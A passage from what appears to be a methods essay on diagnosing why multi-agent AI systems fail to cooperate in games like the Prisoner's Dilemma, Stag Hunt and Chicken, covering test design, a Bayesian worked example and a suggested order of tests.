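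An interaction is a difference between two differences, so estimating it as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many runs in each group. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times and drew their conclusions from averages over many combinations.

Experimenters need to test reward mixing at several levels, because two levels cannot show where a threshold lies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, sharing rewards flips an agent's best choice at a single mixing weight, while in the Stag Hunt it gradually lowers how confident the agent must be that the other will cooperate. An experimenter who tested only individual and fully shared rewards could see full recovery in both games and learn little about why.

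The levels should also lie on both sides of the expected threshold. Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all above the 0.5 threshold for conditional cooperation, and cooperation barely changed. A value below the threshold, such as 0.3, would have been a better test of whether the agents were responding to future rewards. When agents met new partners and could see those partners' records, they cooperated more if another round was less likely. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the incentives, so something other than concern for future rewards must have influenced them.

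### Payoffs, retraining and a return to the original game

Cooperation rates can mislead unless the experimenter also reports payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0% for both the groups with strategic lessons and those with generic remarks. But a group that never contributed could not average more than 200 tokens, so the groups that averaged 251.1 must have made contributions that the rate did not count. At a multiplier of 4.0, messages nearly doubled contributions but raised payoffs by only 5%.

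Retraining makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the agents or from the way they learn. Freezing a group of cooperating agents and training a single newcomer among them reduces this problem. Because its partners are frozen, the newcomer does not face the changing environment that Garrido-Merchán describes. If the newcomer learns to defect and gets more reward by doing so, the cooperative outcome was not an equilibrium. If it learns to cooperate, a coordination failure is more likely, though the newcomer may not have found a way to defect that increases its reward.

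If adding messages, a mediator or shared rewards restores coordination, the experimenter can then bring back the original game to see whether the agents learned a convention or still need the change.

This control needs three precautions. Behaviour can drift with experience, as Charness's students drifted toward hare, so another group should play the original game throughout. A language model must keep the earlier rounds in its context, because otherwise it starts over. Two agents that play many rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma together may continue to cooperate conditionally after the channel closes, so single-round games with changing partners give a clearer answer.

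### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change an experimenter's mind. Suppose that, before the test, a failure is equally likely to be a coordination failure or a conflict of interest. Let *r* be the probability that talk restores cooperation after a coordination failure, and *s* the probability that it does so after a conflict. If cooperation recovers, the probability that the cause was a coordination failure is

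*r* / (*r* + *s*).

If coordination failures and conflicts are equally likely beforehand, and talk restores cooperation in 90% of coordination failures and 10% of conflicts, then a case where talk works has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, probability of being a coordination failure. But people, and perhaps models, keep promises they would gain by breaking, so talk may restore cooperation in more of the conflicts. If it does so in 50% of them, the probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

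If the failure persists, the probability that the cause was a conflict is

(1 − *s*) / [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)].

This gives 90% when talk resolves 10% of conflicts and 83% when it resolves 50%. So promise-keeping weakens the evidence from recovery much more than the evidence from persistence.

Persistence is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest when competence failure is also possible. The table assumes that all the causes considered are equally likely at the start. Each result lists the probabilities of coordination failure, conflict of interest and competence failure, in that order.

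| How often talk restores cooperation | After recovery | After persistence |
|---|---|---|
| **90% of coordination failures, 10% of conflicts** | 90%, 10%, not considered | 10%, 90%, not considered |
| **90% of coordination failures, 50% of conflicts** | 64%, 36%, not considered | 17%, 83%, not considered |
| **As above, and 10% of competence failures** | 60%, 33%, 7% | 7%, 33%, 60% |
| **As above, but 50% of competence failures** | 47%, 26%, 26% | 9%, 45%, 45% |

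If talk rarely helps incompetent agents, a failure that persists after talk now suggests incompetence. A solo test can change that conclusion. Suppose agents pass it in 90% of coordination failures and conflicts but only 20% of competence failures. After a pass, the probabilities are 45% for coordination failure, 45% for conflict and 10% for competence failure. If talk then fails, they become 12.5%, 62.5% and 25%, using the rates in the third row of the table, and conflict is the most likely explanation.

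These recovery rates are invented, but the results of Lorè and colleagues suggest how weak the evidence can be in practice. Messages removed about 60% of the shortfall in mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt and 52% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If these figures were recovery rates, an observer who thought the two games equally likely and then saw a recovery would raise the probability of the Stag Hunt only to 54%. The calculation is crude, because it treats shares of rounds as chances of recovery and because their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may have had a cooperative equilibrium.

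Treating several tests as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose talk and advice each restored cooperation in 90% of coordination failures and 50% of conflicts. If their effects were independent, a second recovery would raise the probability of a coordination failure from 64% to 76%. But a model that goes along with any suggestion might respond to both for the same reason, in which case the probability would stay at 64%.

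### An order of tests for an unknown failure

When the cause is unknown, the tests can be run in the following order, which starts with those that make later results easier to interpret and ends with changes to the agents' rewards.

1. **Competence.** Test each agent alone and then with a scripted partner. If it cannot carry out the plan, improve the agent or simplify the task before going further.
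2. **Talk.** Open a message channel, with one comparison group that has no channel and another that receives meaningless messages. A recovery that depends on the content of the messages favours a coordination failure, unless the agents also keep promises against their own interest.
3. **An adviser.** Recommend a good equilibrium to agents that could not settle on one by talking. Also try advice that an agent would lose by following. If the agent follows this too, its earlier recovery may have been mere deference.
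4. **Reward mixing.** Reduce the weight on each agent's own reward in steps, then restore it. In a single-round game, cooperation that outlasts the change suggests a coordination failure. If agents fail even with a fully shared reward, look again for a learning problem or several equally good plans.

If the tests are independent, their order does not affect the final probabilities, but it does affect the amount of work, since a failed competence test may make the others unnecessary. The best order can also depend on the agents. Reinforcement learners without a language need new training before they can talk, so an experimenter may find it easier to vary their rewards first.

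Delegation and contracts are better used as remedies than as tests, because both can restore cooperation after either kind of failure. In the Bayesian calculation, *r* and *s* would be nearly equal, so a recovery would barely change the probabilities.

### When both causes operate

Many games combine a conflict of interest with a coordination problem, so the tests need not point to a single cause. Chicken, from the second section, is an example. The table gives the drivers' joint payoff when they start from the equilibrium in which both randomise.

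| | Original rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No adviser** | 9.33 | 12 |
| **Best adviser** | 10.5 | 12 |

The share of the failure attributed to each cause depends on which change the experimenter makes first. The drivers begin 2.67 points below the best joint payoff. If the adviser is introduced first, it can recover 1.17 of these points, which would attribute 44% of the failure to coordination, and only a change in incentives can recover the rest. But if the experimenter starts with the shared reward, that change recovers all 2.67 points, leaving none for the adviser. An experimenter should therefore report all four results instead of a single percentage.

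Agents in a group may fail for different reasons. One may be exploiting the others while another has misunderstood the rules, and the group's average will not show this. The scripted-partner test can distinguish these failures because it examines one agent at a time.

It also helps to vary how much the agents' goals conflict, as Yao and colleagues did with their compatibility ratio. When goals were fully compatible, pairs that could talk still lost 12.8% of the possible points, which conflicting goals cannot explain. At a ratio of 0.5, they lost a further 24 percentage points. Disagreement over who should get more probably caused part of this extra loss, but planning may also have been harder, since the agents' favourite purchases were less likely to fit within the supply. Scoring both agents on their joint total would help separate these causes, because it would remove the disagreement while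 leaving the supply just as tight.
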